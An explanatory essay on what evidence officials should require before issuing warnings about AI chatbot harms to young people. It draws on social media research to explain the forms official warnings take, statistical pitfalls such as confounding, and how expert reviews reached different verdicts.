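# What evidence officials should require before issuing warnings about AI harms

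## Kinds of official warning and the terms used to judge evidence

An official warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement by a public body that AI systems cause or may cause a harm, usually with recommendations for what to do about it. Governments have long issued warnings about tobacco, alcohol and unsafe products. They now face calls to do the same for AI, especially for chatbots used by children and teenagers. The research is still new, and researchers disagree about what it shows.

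An official who warns too early may raise a false alarm, which is a warning about a harm that turns out to be absent or negligible. If the warning comes too late or never, people are left exposed to a real harm, and this error is called a missed harm. Suppose a town's health office tells parents to keep their children off a homework chatbot, and a good trial later finds that the chatbot did no damage. Families have given up a useful tool unnecessarily, and they may ignore the office's next warning. If the office instead waits two years for the trial, and the trial does find damage, children have suffered it for those two years. Requiring more evidence before a warning makes false alarms rarer but missed harms more common, and only better or faster evidence reduces both.

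The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Officials can lose trust by warning on weak evidence or by waiting for stronger evidence. When the Office of the US Surgeon General, which advises the public on health, warned about children's screen use in May 2026, Reason's *The Surgeon General's Screen Warning Is Not Science* (2026) called the evidence "surprisingly weak". Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes how experts alienate people who have experienced a harm themselves by telling them to wait for more research.

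### Four forms of warning

Official warnings differ in who issues them, whom they address and what they can require people to do. The best-known American form is the Surgeon General's advisory. *Reports and Publications*, from the Department of Health and Human Services, distinguishes advisories from two weightier documents: Surgeon General's Reports, which are comprehensive scientific reviews, and Calls to Action, which are science-based summaries meant to prompt a response. Advisories are typically shorter than either. The *Surgeon General's Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* (2026) says that an advisory "calls the American people's attention to an urgent public health issue" and offers recommendations for addressing it. The office reserves advisories for significant challenges that need immediate awareness and action. This definition is based on urgency and importance and sets no minimum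 standard of evidence.

An advisory also isn't legally binding. The 2026 advisory lists things that technology companies "can" do, such as displaying a warning before each use, but a company that ignores the list breaks no law. Rachel Treisman wrote in Michigan Public's *The surgeon general declared gun violence a public health crisis* (2024) that the recommendations in a 2024 advisory on firearms were strongly worded but "not enforceable", and that nationwide universal background checks would take an act of Congress. An advisory can still attract attention and allies. Ten medical, public health and children's groups published statements of support alongside the firearms advisory. The office's most celebrated success, however, was a full Report, the 1964 document on smoking that Treisman says is credited with saving an estimated 8 million lives.

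Consumer protection bodies and product regulators issue consumer or safety alerts to people who buy or use a product. *AI companion chatbots raise safety concerns for kids, regulators warn* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed one such alert to radio listeners in Tennessee. Regulators warned that companion chatbots, which are AI systems that companies design, or people use, for sustained personal or emotional conversation, pose emotional and safety risks to children and teenagers. They urged parents to set boundaries and monitor use. An alert like this does not change the makers' legal duties.

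Experts can also warn a regulator without warning the public. Under the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, a scientific panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must give the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and a point of contact at the provider. The implementing rules, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), require the agreement of at least a simple majority of the members. The Commission appointed 60 experts, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so an alert from the full panel needs at least 31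 votes.

The Commission may then use its enforcement powers to investigate. Those powers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. "Reason to suspect" is a far lower standard than proof of harm. This lower standard is easier to defend here than in a public warning, because a mistaken alert leads to an unnecessary investigation rather than wrong advice to millions of parents.

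The most forceful form is the compelled warning, which the law requires a company to display on its own product, as with the American alcohol label. The Consumer Federation of America explains that Treasury officials, in consultation with the Surgeon General, must tell Congress when the label's wording needs updating. The federation therefore welcomed the Surgeon General's advisory on alcohol and cancer, which could not itself change the label, as a step towards changing the law. In June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then Surgeon General, called for warning labels on social media too. The Washington Examiner's *Surgeon general advisory raises concern about screen time for children and teenagers* quotes his reason, that the platforms are "associated with significant mental harms for adolescents". The word "associated" matters because an association does not establish that the platforms cause the harms.

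### What the statistics mean

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 teenagers, 200 use a companion chatbot every day. Of those 200, 30 (15%) report low mood, compared with 80 (10%) of the other 800. Daily use and low mood are therefore associated, which means only that they vary together. A causal claim goes further, because the chatbot caused low mood only if some of those 30 teenagers would have felt better without it.

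One rival explanation is confounding, the distortion that arises when a third factor affects both the suspected cause and the outcome. Suppose lonely teenagers are more likely to take up the chatbot and also more likely to feel low. Splitting the same invented survey by loneliness might give this:

| | Daily users with low mood | Other teenagers with low mood |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 25 of 100 (25%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
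| Not lonely | 5 of 100 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| Everyone | 30 of 200 (15%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The chatbot makes no difference to lonely teenagers or to the rest. Users look worse off overall because half of them are lonely, compared with a quarter of teenagers who don't use it. Researchers can correct for this only if they asked about loneliness.

Another possibility is reverse causation, where the outcome brings about the supposed cause. If the 30 unhappy users were already unhappy in the spring, and the chatbot came out in the summer, their unhappiness may have led them to use it. A survey that questions people only once cannot show which came first. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of chatbot companionship and well-being, acknowledged that it could not rule out confounding or reverse causation.

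A gap between users and others can also arise by chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repeated surveys. In the invented survey, the gap is 5 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 10.4, so the data are compatible with no gap at all. Surveying ten times as many teenagers, with the same percentages, would narrow the interval to between 3.3 and 6.7. The larger sample would not remove the confounding by loneliness, however, because the interval accounts only for chance differences in who is sampled.

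The same survey result can also be reported as a relative risk or an absolute difference, which can give quite different impressions. The relative risk is 15% divided by 10%, or 1.5, so daily users are "50% more likely" to report low mood. The absolute difference is 5 extra cases for every 100 users. For a rare harm, the absolute difference can be tiny even when the relative risk is the same. If 3 in 100,000 users and 2 in 100,000 non-users needed hospital treatment, the relative risk would again be 1.5, but the absolute difference would be one person in 100,000.

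Many studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it. Here they are 30 to 170 for users and 80 to 720 for the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.6. That is close to the relative risk because low mood is fairly uncommon in this survey. If 60% of users and 40% of the others had low mood, the relative risk would still be 1.5, but the odds ratio would be 2.25, and it would be a serious mistake to read that as "more than twice as likely."

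Researchers who score mood on a scale often report a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. They write it *d*, or *g* when they correct for small samples. If teenagers who are daily users average 68 points on a well-being scale, other teenagers average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the other teenagers would score above the average daily user, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

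A correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Suppose *r* between teenagers' daily hours on a chatbot and their well-being scores is −0.1, and the standard deviations are one hour and 10 points. Teenagers who spend an extra hour a day then score one point lower on average, and differences in hours account for 1% of the variation in scores. Both *d* and *r* are effect sizes, which measure how large a difference or association is, not how sure anyone can be of it.

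A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk is how likely and how severe that harm is, given people's actual exposure. A chatbot that can coach a teenager through a dangerous fast is a hazard. The risk is small if it does so once in ten million conversations and large if it does so whenever someone mentions their weight. A tester who uses ingenious prompts to get the coaching has demonstrated the hazard but has not yet measured the risk.

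### Why social media is a useful comparison, and where it fails

Officials have already faced this problem with social media and teenagers' mental health, the subject of one Surgeon General's advisory in 2023 and a large part of another in 2026. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, use two decades of that research to identify mistakes that AI researchers could avoid. They cite figures from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, showing that two in five British children aged 7 to 12 and four in five teenagers were already using generative AI, a faster uptake than social media's. In the United States, about two-thirds of teenagers use chatbots and three in ten do so daily, according to surveys that Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) reviews in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*. Fast uptake also affects the evidence, because once nearly everyone uses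 a product, few non-users remain for comparison, and those few tend to be unusual. Social media had reached that point by 2023, when the U.S. Surgeon General's *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* reported that up to 95% of teenagers used it.

Companies hold the best data in both cases. Platforms record in detail what their users do, but Mansfield and colleagues find that independent scientists have seen such records only in "vanishingly rare cases". *The Rise of AI Companions* instead uses chats donated by users of Character.AI, a companion service. The researchers still could not see the company's moderation rules or design changes, and could not tell whether the product had changed between November 2022 and January 2025. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, AI researchers ask policymakers to set up reporting by leading developers that would generate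 evidence.

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) describes a self-sustaining cycle. Companies underfund safety research and leave it to outside scientists who lack money and data. Good causal evidence then arrives late, and without it the case is weaker for regulation that might have made the companies pay for the research. Matias told the University of Cambridge that products change "on a daily or weekly basis", so a study can be out of date before it is finished.

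The evidence is thinnest for minors, the users officials most want to protect. Mansfield and colleagues consider it impractical to assign children at random to different patterns of social media use, and note that research partnerships with companies tend to exclude under-age users for privacy reasons.

Some critics think the comparison with social media has already done damage. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and argues that many copy ineffective social media measures such as age verification and blanket bans. This is a good reason not to copy the remedies, but the lessons about evidence still apply because confounding works the same way whatever the product.

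Other differences between chatbots and social media do affect the evidence. A chatbot converses with its user, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes AI companions as combining features of social media and gaming with "unprecedented intimacy and personalization". In a British survey that Neugnot-Cerioli cites, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of vulnerable children. Each user's exposure is a private exchange tailored to that user, so hours of use are an even poorer measure for chatbots than for social media.

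Chatbots are also less stable than social media platforms. Social media companies change their platforms constantly, but feeds, followers and "likes" have lasted for well over a decade, so an old study of them still has some bearing on the present. A company can replace the model underlying a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, and Neugnot-Cerioli warns that findings can become outdated within months. Officials can therefore draw on the social media field's methods and its list of errors, but they cannot apply its effect sizes to chatbots. A small average association between social media and low mood would be no evidence that chatbots are either harmless or harmful.

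The comparison is weakest for harms that could be sudden and very large. Social media researchers mostly look for gradual harms across many users, which surveys can pick up, but a sudden disaster would show up in population data only after it had happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes dangers of this kind, such as help with biological weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. For dangers that may come with future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

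## Reviewing the research: how expert bodies reached different verdicts

Between 2023 and 2026, the Surgeon General's office and two expert bodies outside government reviewed the research on young people and screens and came to different conclusions. Officials who want to warn about AI will have to start with a review of their own. The social media reviews show how much a verdict can depend on which question reviewers ask and how carefully they report the studies.

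### The making of the two advisories

For the 2023 advisory, staff of the U.S. Surgeon General searched electronically for research articles in English and asked experts to suggest others. They prioritized meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of several studies, and systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers set the question, the search terms and the rules for including studies in advance, and publish them so that others can repeat the search. The office did not conduct a systematic review itself. It called its work a "substantial review" and "not an exhaustive review of the literature", and it gave no search terms.

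The office acknowledged that most of the research was correlational, dealt with adults or young adults, and had produced a range of results. It still recommended further limits on children's access because there was not enough evidence to call social media "sufficiently safe" for them.

The U.S. Surgeon General's office described almost the same procedure for its May 2026 advisory, and this time stated outright that the findings did not come from a "formal systematic review". The subject was also much wider than in the 2023 advisory, which dealt with social media and left out studies of online gaming. The new advisory covered every kind of screen, from television to chatbots, and every age from birth to 18.

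Four of the 68 references in the 2026 advisory were unpublished papers still under peer review. The advisory cites three of them for its claims that teenagers who use social media frequently are more likely to drink, smoke or use marijuana, have worse cardiovascular health and get lower grades, so readers who doubted these claims had no published paper to consult. Stephanie Haridopolos, whom the advisory lists among its own leadership, co-wrote the fourth.

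The office disclosed that it had used ChatGPT "for text editing purposes" and said it had verified all the references. Two links in the reference list, both to government pages, carry a tag naming chatgpt.com as their origin, which suggests that someone also used the chatbot to find those pages. That is harmless in itself, but it shows why a disclosure should list every use of the software.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, invoked the precautionary principle in a covering letter, stating it as "action cannot wait until all evidence is available." This is a reason not to demand complete evidence, but it does not establish how much is enough.

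The advisory carried the Surgeon General's authority, but no Surgeon General was in office to answer for it. The post had been empty since January 2025, according to The Star's *A vacant surgeon general’s office issues a warning about screen time* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Staff in the office and the health department wrote the advisory, among them Haridopolos and Stefanie Spear, a close adviser to Kennedy.

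Candice Odgers, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, who studies the health effects of screen use, told the newspaper that much of the research does not show social media to be a major predictor of mental health problems. She thinks it suggests instead that children who are already struggling spend more time online. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, called the advisory "a little too certain".

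The advisory's text partly supports both critics. Its evidence summary says that much of the research is associational, that researchers measured screen use in different ways and that studies have found "positive, negative, mixed, or no effects". It also includes a finding that children with social and emotional difficulties may be more likely to develop harmful screen habits, as Odgers argues. The office still judged that there was "sufficient evidence of potential harms" to act, but did not explain how it had weighed the mixed findings.

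### The National Academies and the psychologists

The National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) came out of a slower process. The National Academies are private institutions chartered by Congress to advise the United States on science. Foundations including Ford and MacArthur paid for the study. An 11-member committee, with specialists in fields from paediatrics to law and computing, met six times between January and September 2023.

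According to the National Academies' list of speakers, the committee heard from people on opposite sides. One was the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose later book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) blames smartphones and social media for a rise in teenage mental illness. Another was Odgers, who disputes that. Eleven young people described their own experience over three video meetings.

The committee focused on research from January 2018 to May 2023 and searched by hand for older landmark studies. It stated that its chapter on health effects "is not a systematic review", so its report, the most thorough of these documents, has the same formal shortcoming as the Surgeon General's. The committee concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population.

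The committee accepted that some features of social media can hurt some young people, and the National Academies' summary allows that restrictions would be justified if the overall experience ranged from harmful to neutral. But the committee also found benefits, particularly for teenagers who lack support offline, and it judged broad restrictions "neither practical nor desirable". That judgement depends on how much weight the benefits deserve as well as on the evidence of harm.

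*Health Advisory on Social Media Use in Adolescence* (2023) is advice from a professional body, the American Psychological Association (APA), not a government advisory. APA president Thema Bryant formed a panel to examine the research and make recommendations. Her summary, in Medical Xpress' *Advisory panel issues recommendations for adolescent social media use* (2023), was that social media is "neither inherently harmful nor beneficial to our youth". In a follow-up, the APA (2024) set out findings that might help lawmakers and inform safety standards.

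| Document | Aim | Length | Review method | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Surgeon General, 2023 | Draw attention to growing concerns and recommend action | 25 pages | Searches and experts' suggestions | Not enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe |
| American Psychological Association, 2023 | Give parents, schools and others recommendations | 6 pages | Expert panel | Neither inherently harmful nor beneficial |
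| National Academies, 2024 | Weigh harms and benefits, and plan further research | 287 pages | Committee, hearings and literature mostly from 2018 to 2023 | Research does not support a claim of population-wide effects |
| American Psychological Association, 2024 | Inform policy and safety standards | 11 pages | Summary of existing psychological research | Particular platform features need changing |
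| U.S. Surgeon General, 2026 | Warn about all screens and recommend action | 42 pages | Searches and experts' suggestions, with some unpublished papers | Enough evidence of potential harms to act |

The seemingly opposite conclusions of the 2023 advisory and the National Academies report can both be true. The Surgeon General's office asked whether anyone had shown social media to be safe, while the committee asked whether anyone had shown it to cause harm. If the best study of a chatbot found somewhere between zero and ten extra cases of low mood per hundred users, it would show neither that the chatbot was safe nor that it caused harm.

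The office placed the burden of proof on companies, as the United States does with toys and medicines, which makers must test for safety before selling them. The committee placed it on those who claimed harm. Officials cannot determine from research which approach is right, so they should choose one openly before they read the studies.

The 2026 advisory is harder to compare with the others. It draws on studies published up to three years after the committee's search ended, and many of its claims concern toddlers, eyesight or sleep, so its conclusions differ partly because it covers later research on other subjects.

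### Comparing the reviewers' sources

In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) tested whether the bodies disagreed because they had read different research. They compared the 2023 advisory, the National Academies report and the psychologists' two documents, which they counted as one. Together these contained 1,063 citations. After removing duplicates and sources other than journal articles, the researchers had 617 articles, 355 of them mainly about the effects of social media.

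Only 4 of the 617 articles appeared in all three reference lists, which gives the chapter's headline figure of under 1% overlap. Another 20 appeared in two of the three, so about 4% appeared in more than one. The headline figure exaggerates the problem because the lists differed so much in length. The National Academies cited 527 journal articles, the psychologists 77 and the Surgeon General 64. Even if every article on the shorter lists had also appeared on the longer ones, the overlap would have been only about 12%. Still, 4 shared articles out of a possible 64 is very few for documents on the same subject published within a year of one another.

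The researchers then had ChatGPT-4o-mini sort the 355 articles by their abstracts. It had agreed with a human coder more than 90% of the time on a test of 25 articles. About 36% were reviews of other studies and 31% were surveys or similar observational studies. Only 59 articles, or 17%, used a method that could plausibly support a conclusion about cause.

That share was 31% in the Surgeon General's references and 15% in the National Academies'. After correcting for the number of comparisons they made, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. They concluded that the three bodies had used broadly similar kinds of evidence. But the Surgeon General's list had only 49 relevant articles, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

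If the evidence was similar, the bodies must have diverged mostly in how they handled it, so the researchers checked citations against the studies. The worst mismatch was in the psychologists' 2024 document, which stated that infinite scroll is particularly risky for young people, who are less able than adults to stop. The study it cited examined how parental hostility, violent neighbourhoods and discrimination harmed self-control in Mexican-American teenagers. That study drew no conclusions about social media and did not compare teenagers with adults. The document also cited research on laptops in classrooms to support a claim about the lack of time limits on social media.

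Other citations were accurate but left out useful detail. A large British study found sensitive periods at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. The National Academies committee reported those ages, while the psychologists wrote only that risks were likely to be greater "in early adolescence". That wording might wrongly reassure the parents of a 15-year-old boy.

The chapter's criticism of the U.S. Surgeon General's advisory is weaker. The advisory cites a review of self-harm content to support its claim that such posts can normalise self-harm, and the researchers object that the advisory leaves out the review's evidence of users supporting one another. The passage does omit the finding that users also encouraged each other to stop or to seek treatment, but it begins by acknowledging that social media gives some people "a sense of community".

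Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found that the National Academies committee discussed the limitations of studies most often, followed by the Surgeon General's office and then the psychologists. The committee also reported results that complicated its account. For instance, after describing how laptops can distract students, it added that an experiment with a classroom ban had found no benefit, because students without laptops stayed away.

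Andrew Przybylski, the chapter's second author, is a party to the wider dispute. The chapter cites his papers, among others, as evidence of small or mixed effects, and it gives the highest rating to the report whose conclusion is closest to his own work. He also co-wrote the British study on sensitive ages, one of the four articles that all three bodies cited. In 2025 Haidt and three colleagues published a critique of three studies he had co-written, and he replied that their commentary was flawed.

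The citation errors still deserve attention, since anyone can confirm them by opening the cited papers. The judgements about balance and tone deserve more caution, because Sophie Lloyd-Hurwitz did most of that coding alone, the pair had not registered their analysis in advance, and they collected examples without auditing every citation. They also wrongly describe the National Academies' work as a systematic review and date it to December 2024, although Medical Xpress' *Social media and adolescent mental health* (2024) had covered it that February.

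### Conflicts of interest

Because companies decide who sees their data, they can influence this research without funding it. The National Academies committee accepted some of the companies' reasons for secrecy, since algorithms are trade secrets and users' records could be used for surveillance or blackmail. But a researcher who needs a company's permission to use its data has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

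Leaks are a poor substitute for access to company data. In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen released internal Facebook documents in which company researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The National Academies committee noted that nobody could verify the methods or validity of that research. Officials therefore could not properly assess the evidence.

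In October 2026, Odgers (2026) wrote in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* that the London *Times* had suggested that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid her and others to criticise Haidt's book. She said that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her to shape what she says in public. She also said that her assessment agrees with that of the National Academies committee, which found small effects and weak associations.

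Odgers's denial rests on her own word, and the agreement is not wholly independent confirmation, because she was one of the people the committee heard from. But whether she was paid does not determine whether her criticism is right. Officials can test the criticism against the studies, and they can ask for financial declarations before anyone makes an accusation.

Those declarations should cover more than company money. A successful book gives its author a stake in its argument, and researchers on either side may find it hard to abandon a position they have defended for years. Reviewers also tend to know their own work best. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found that members of the psychologists' panel had written about 20% of the works it cited, compared with about 3% for the National Academies committee.

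### Steps of a sound review

The chapter ends by recommending six practices: accurate citation, enough context for each study, open discussion of limitations, attention to contrary findings, language that matches the reviewers' confidence, and a public account of their methods. Officials could apply them in the following order, illustrated here with a health office that wants to know whether companion chatbots worsen teenagers' mood.

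1. Publish the question and the search method first. The question might be whether daily use of a companion chatbot increases depressive symptoms in 13- to 17-year-olds, compared with little or no use. The office should also state whether it is looking for proof of harm or proof of safety, which databases and search terms it will use, and when the search will end. Much of the newest chatbot research is unpublished, so excluding it would be costly. The office can include such papers if it makes the drafts public and marks every claim that depends on them.

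2. Grade every study by the same written rules. The grade should reflect how well the method can separate cause from association, and how closely the participants resemble the teenagers whom the warning would address. Reviewers need to read the full paper for this. They should also record which chatbot the study tested and when, because the product may have changed since.

3. Check the citations. Someone who did not write the draft should open each source and mark the passage that supports the claim. At an hour each, the 68 references in the 2026 advisory would take one person less than two working weeks. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski suggest dedicated checking staff or outside audits. If staff use AI to find, summarise or edit material, the office should list those tasks.

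4. Declare interests before the work begins. Everyone involved should list research funding, paid advice, access to company data, relevant books and their own papers on the subject. Nobody should grade a study that they helped to write.

5. Send the draft to outside reviewers. The National Academies chose reviewers for their diverse perspectives and appointed two people to make sure that the committee considered every comment. The reviewers did not have to endorse the conclusions, and they did not see the final draft. Their comments stayed confidential, which may have encouraged frankness but prevents readers from seeing what they objected to. A health office could publish the comments without names, together with its replies.

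6. Keep a record of dissent. The chapter suggests recruiting authors with opposing views and asking them to state what evidence would change their conclusions. Suppose one reviewer believes that chatbot users feel worse only because lonely teenagers seek out chatbots. The office should print that view beside the main finding and name a study that would test it, such as one that measures loneliness before teenagers start using the product.

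## Judging associations between social media use and poor mental health

Most of the studies that a reviewer has to grade only observe what teenagers already do. Researchers either question each teenager once or, in longitudinal or cohort studies, return to the same teenagers over months or years. Both designs can show that heavy users of social media have more symptoms of depression than light users. A longitudinal study can also show whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first, which weakens some rival explanations but not others.

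### Surveys that question teenagers once

Yvonne Kelly, Cara Booker and colleagues analysed the answers of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in *Social Media Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2019). Girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media scored 50% higher on a questionnaire about depressive symptoms than girls who spent one to three hours. Among boys, the difference was 35%. These percentages compare scores, so they don't show how many more teenagers were depressed. For example, a score of 6 is 50% higher than a score of 4, but girls with either score may be well.

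For a warning, the more useful figure is how many teenagers had symptoms serious enough to concern a clinician. ISER's *Depression links with social media twice as high among girls*, a summary from Booker's research institute at the University of Essex, reports such symptoms in 12% of light users and 38% of those on five hours or more. The gap is large, but the survey can't show how much of it social media caused.

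The researchers also examined how social media might lead to depression, and found that the most important pathways were poor sleep and online harassment. In their statistical model, they assumed the direction of each step. But a teenager who is awake because of worry may pick up the phone at night, and a single survey cannot distinguish that teenager from one kept awake by the phone.

In the 2023 advisory, the U.S. Surgeon General cited this study for the statement that greater social media use "predicted" poor sleep, low self-esteem and higher depression scores. Statisticians use "predicted" even when they mean only that one answer helps to guess another, but parents will probably think it means that the social media use came first. The Surgeon General did describe such research as correlational in the same paragraph, but officials would do better to reserve "predicted" for studies that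 measured use before the outcome.

### The claim of "double the risk"

The advisory cited a longitudinal study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which those who spent more than three hours a day on social media "faced double the risk" of poor mental health outcomes, "including symptoms of depression and anxiety". The researchers adjusted for the teenagers' mental health at the start, so the study is better evidence than a single survey.

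The sample matches that of a 2019 paper by Kira Riehm and colleagues, which includes details the advisory's sentence leaves out. Riehm's team compared heavy users with teenagers who used no social media. Such teenagers are scarce (only 4% of girls and 10% of boys in the British survey) and may be unusual in other ways. The doubling applied to having emotional and behavioural problems together. The increase was smaller for emotional problems alone, such as depression and anxiety. A parent who reads the advisory would attach the larger figure to the wrong outcome, and would not know how common the problems were to begin with.

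More recently, Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, asked London pupils aged 11 or 12 how long they spent on social networks and measured their symptoms about two years later. Pupils who had reported more than three hours a day had 1.70 times the odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 2.42) compared with those who had reported half an hour or less.

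Overall, 14.3% of the pupils had symptoms at that level. If 13% of light users did, an odds ratio of 1.70 would put heavy users at about 20%, or 7 extra cases per 100. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* reached a similar figure using annual surveys of 1,195 Melbourne students. It estimated 6.3 extra cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 (interval 2.7 to 9.9) among those who used social media for more than two hours a day, compared with those who used it for less than one hour. The researchers call this an effect, which is right only if they measured every important confounder.

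The London results show why that condition matters. Before adjustment, heavy users had 1.80 times the odds of more severe depressive symptoms. After Shen and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, parents' occupations and the children's earlier emotional and peer problems, the ratio fell to 1.47. They did not adjust for family conflict, for example, and nobody can tell from these data how much further the ratio would fall if they had.

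The study also lost many participants. Of the 6,590 pupils who began it, only 2,316 had the complete data needed for the analysis of depression. Those who dropped out had reported more social media use than those who stayed. If they were also the pupils whose mood worsened most, the true association may be stronger than the published one.

### Small correlations and the argument over blending

While these studies compare heavy users with light ones, others measure how closely use and well-being vary together across all teenagers. Their results sound much less alarming. The best-known is a 2019 paper by the psychologist Amy Orben and Przybylski. *Improving Transparency*, the version in Orben's thesis, analysed three American and British datasets covering 355,358 adolescents. It found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation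 of about −0.06.

Orben used specification curve analysis, a method that addresses the freedom researchers have when analysing a large survey. Suppose a survey contains three questions about screen use and four about well-being, and a researcher can choose whether to adjust for family background. That makes 24 defensible analyses (3 × 4 × 2). A researcher who publishes only one can pick the most striking, perhaps unintentionally. In a specification curve analysis, the researcher runs all 24, ranks the results from most negative to most positive and reports the whole range, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on a handful of choices. Real datasets can allow millions or even billions of combinations.

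For comparison, Orben ran similar analyses for other parts of teenagers' lives, such as sleep, breakfast and illicit drugs, and concluded that the association with technology was probably too small to justify a change in policy.

Haidt and his research partner Zach Rausch object that an average over so many things can hide a serious harm. The datasets support their objection. One American survey combined video games, texting, YouTube and social media in a single question. The analysis also counted hours of television and, in Britain, whether a teenager owned a computer. The measures of well-being ranged from suicide attempts to feelings about schoolwork.

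Combining groups or outcomes can hide an association. Suppose that heavy social media use makes 4 in every 100 girls depressed and has no effect on boys. A study of equal numbers of girls and boys would find an effect of only 2 in 100. If heavy users also had better friendships, and the researchers combined mood and friendship into one well-being score, even that effect might disappear. Similarly, a large meta-analysis by Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues found almost no association between social media use and overall well-being, but did find associations with depression and anxiety.

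The best reply is that narrowing the question can produce false positives. If a researcher tests 20 combinations of sex, platform and symptom, and no real association exists in any of them, there is a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level, assuming the tests are independent. A reported harm to, say, 13-year-old girls who use one particular app would then be due to chance. Specification curves guard against this, but only for the measures the researcher includes. If a survey has many questions on television and one on social media, the curve will mostly reflect television.

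Officials can avoid these dangers by naming the product, the outcome and the group before looking at the results, and then accepting whatever the studies find. Depression is an obvious outcome to name because it is the one parents and ministers ask about.

Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026) separated outcomes in this way in *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, a meta-analysis of 153 longitudinal studies of children and teenagers, 69 of them on social media. Greater social media use was associated with more depression (a correlation of 0.09, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.12), more self-harm or suicidal thinking (0.11), more substance use (0.14) and slightly lower grades (−0.07). These associations are larger than Orben's, as the critics said they would be, but still small. The case for separating girls from boys is weaker. Kelly's team found a stronger association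 among girls, but Teague's found few differences by sex and warned that they had little data for such comparisons.

A correlation of 0.09 means that differences in use account for about 0.8% of the variation in depression. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, emphasized how small this is in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*, saying that screen time "might predict barely 1% or less" of mental health outcomes. In their paper, Teague's team argued that small effects add up across a population, and noted that these associations were about as large as those reported for physical inactivity and unhealthy diets.

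Percentages of variation can make an association look trivial. If social media use and depression both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.09 means that about 53% of the heavier-using half of teenagers fall in the more depressed half, compared with 47% of the lighter-using half. Few parents would notice such a difference in their own child, but if social media use caused it, it could affect many thousands of teenagers across a country's schools.

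Teague and colleagues' evidence is weakest on that proviso. Only about a fifth of their effect sizes were adjusted for the outcome at the start of the study. Without that adjustment, the order of events proves little about cause. A girl who is depressed at 13 is likely to be depressed at 14. If she also uses social media heavily at 13, her use will precede her later depression even if it did nothing to cause it. It is somewhat reassuring that the association with depression remained when the team kept only the studies they rated as good.

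Orben told the Science Media Centre that the new meta-analysis's results were associations and not definite evidence of harm, because most of the studies did not account for two-way effects or for traits that lead to both heavy use and poor outcomes. Even so, she said that it strengthened the claim that there might be harm, and that clear action to safeguard young people was "welcome and necessary".

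Most studies rely on teenagers' own estimates of their hours, and errors in those estimates make the associations harder to judge. Random errors make an association look weaker than it is, but if unhappy teenagers overestimate their use, it looks stronger. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, the association between social media use and behavioural problems was 0.07 when an app logged the use and 0.12 when teenagers reported it for the same period, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Teague's team found the opposite for positive development, which includes self-esteem and coping. There, logged use gave the stronger association, so officials can't assume that self-reports always exaggerate the association.

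### Which came first

Odgers thinks the evidence mainly shows that struggling teenagers spend more time online. Haidt and Rausch argue that social media itself makes many teenagers depressed, citing longitudinal studies and experiments in which people cut down their use. Both can happen at once, so some of the disagreement is about emphasis.

*Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions* reports that British adolescents with a diagnosed mental health condition say they spend more time on social media than those without one. This finding supports Odgers's view, but it is also consistent with social media having made some of those adolescents ill.

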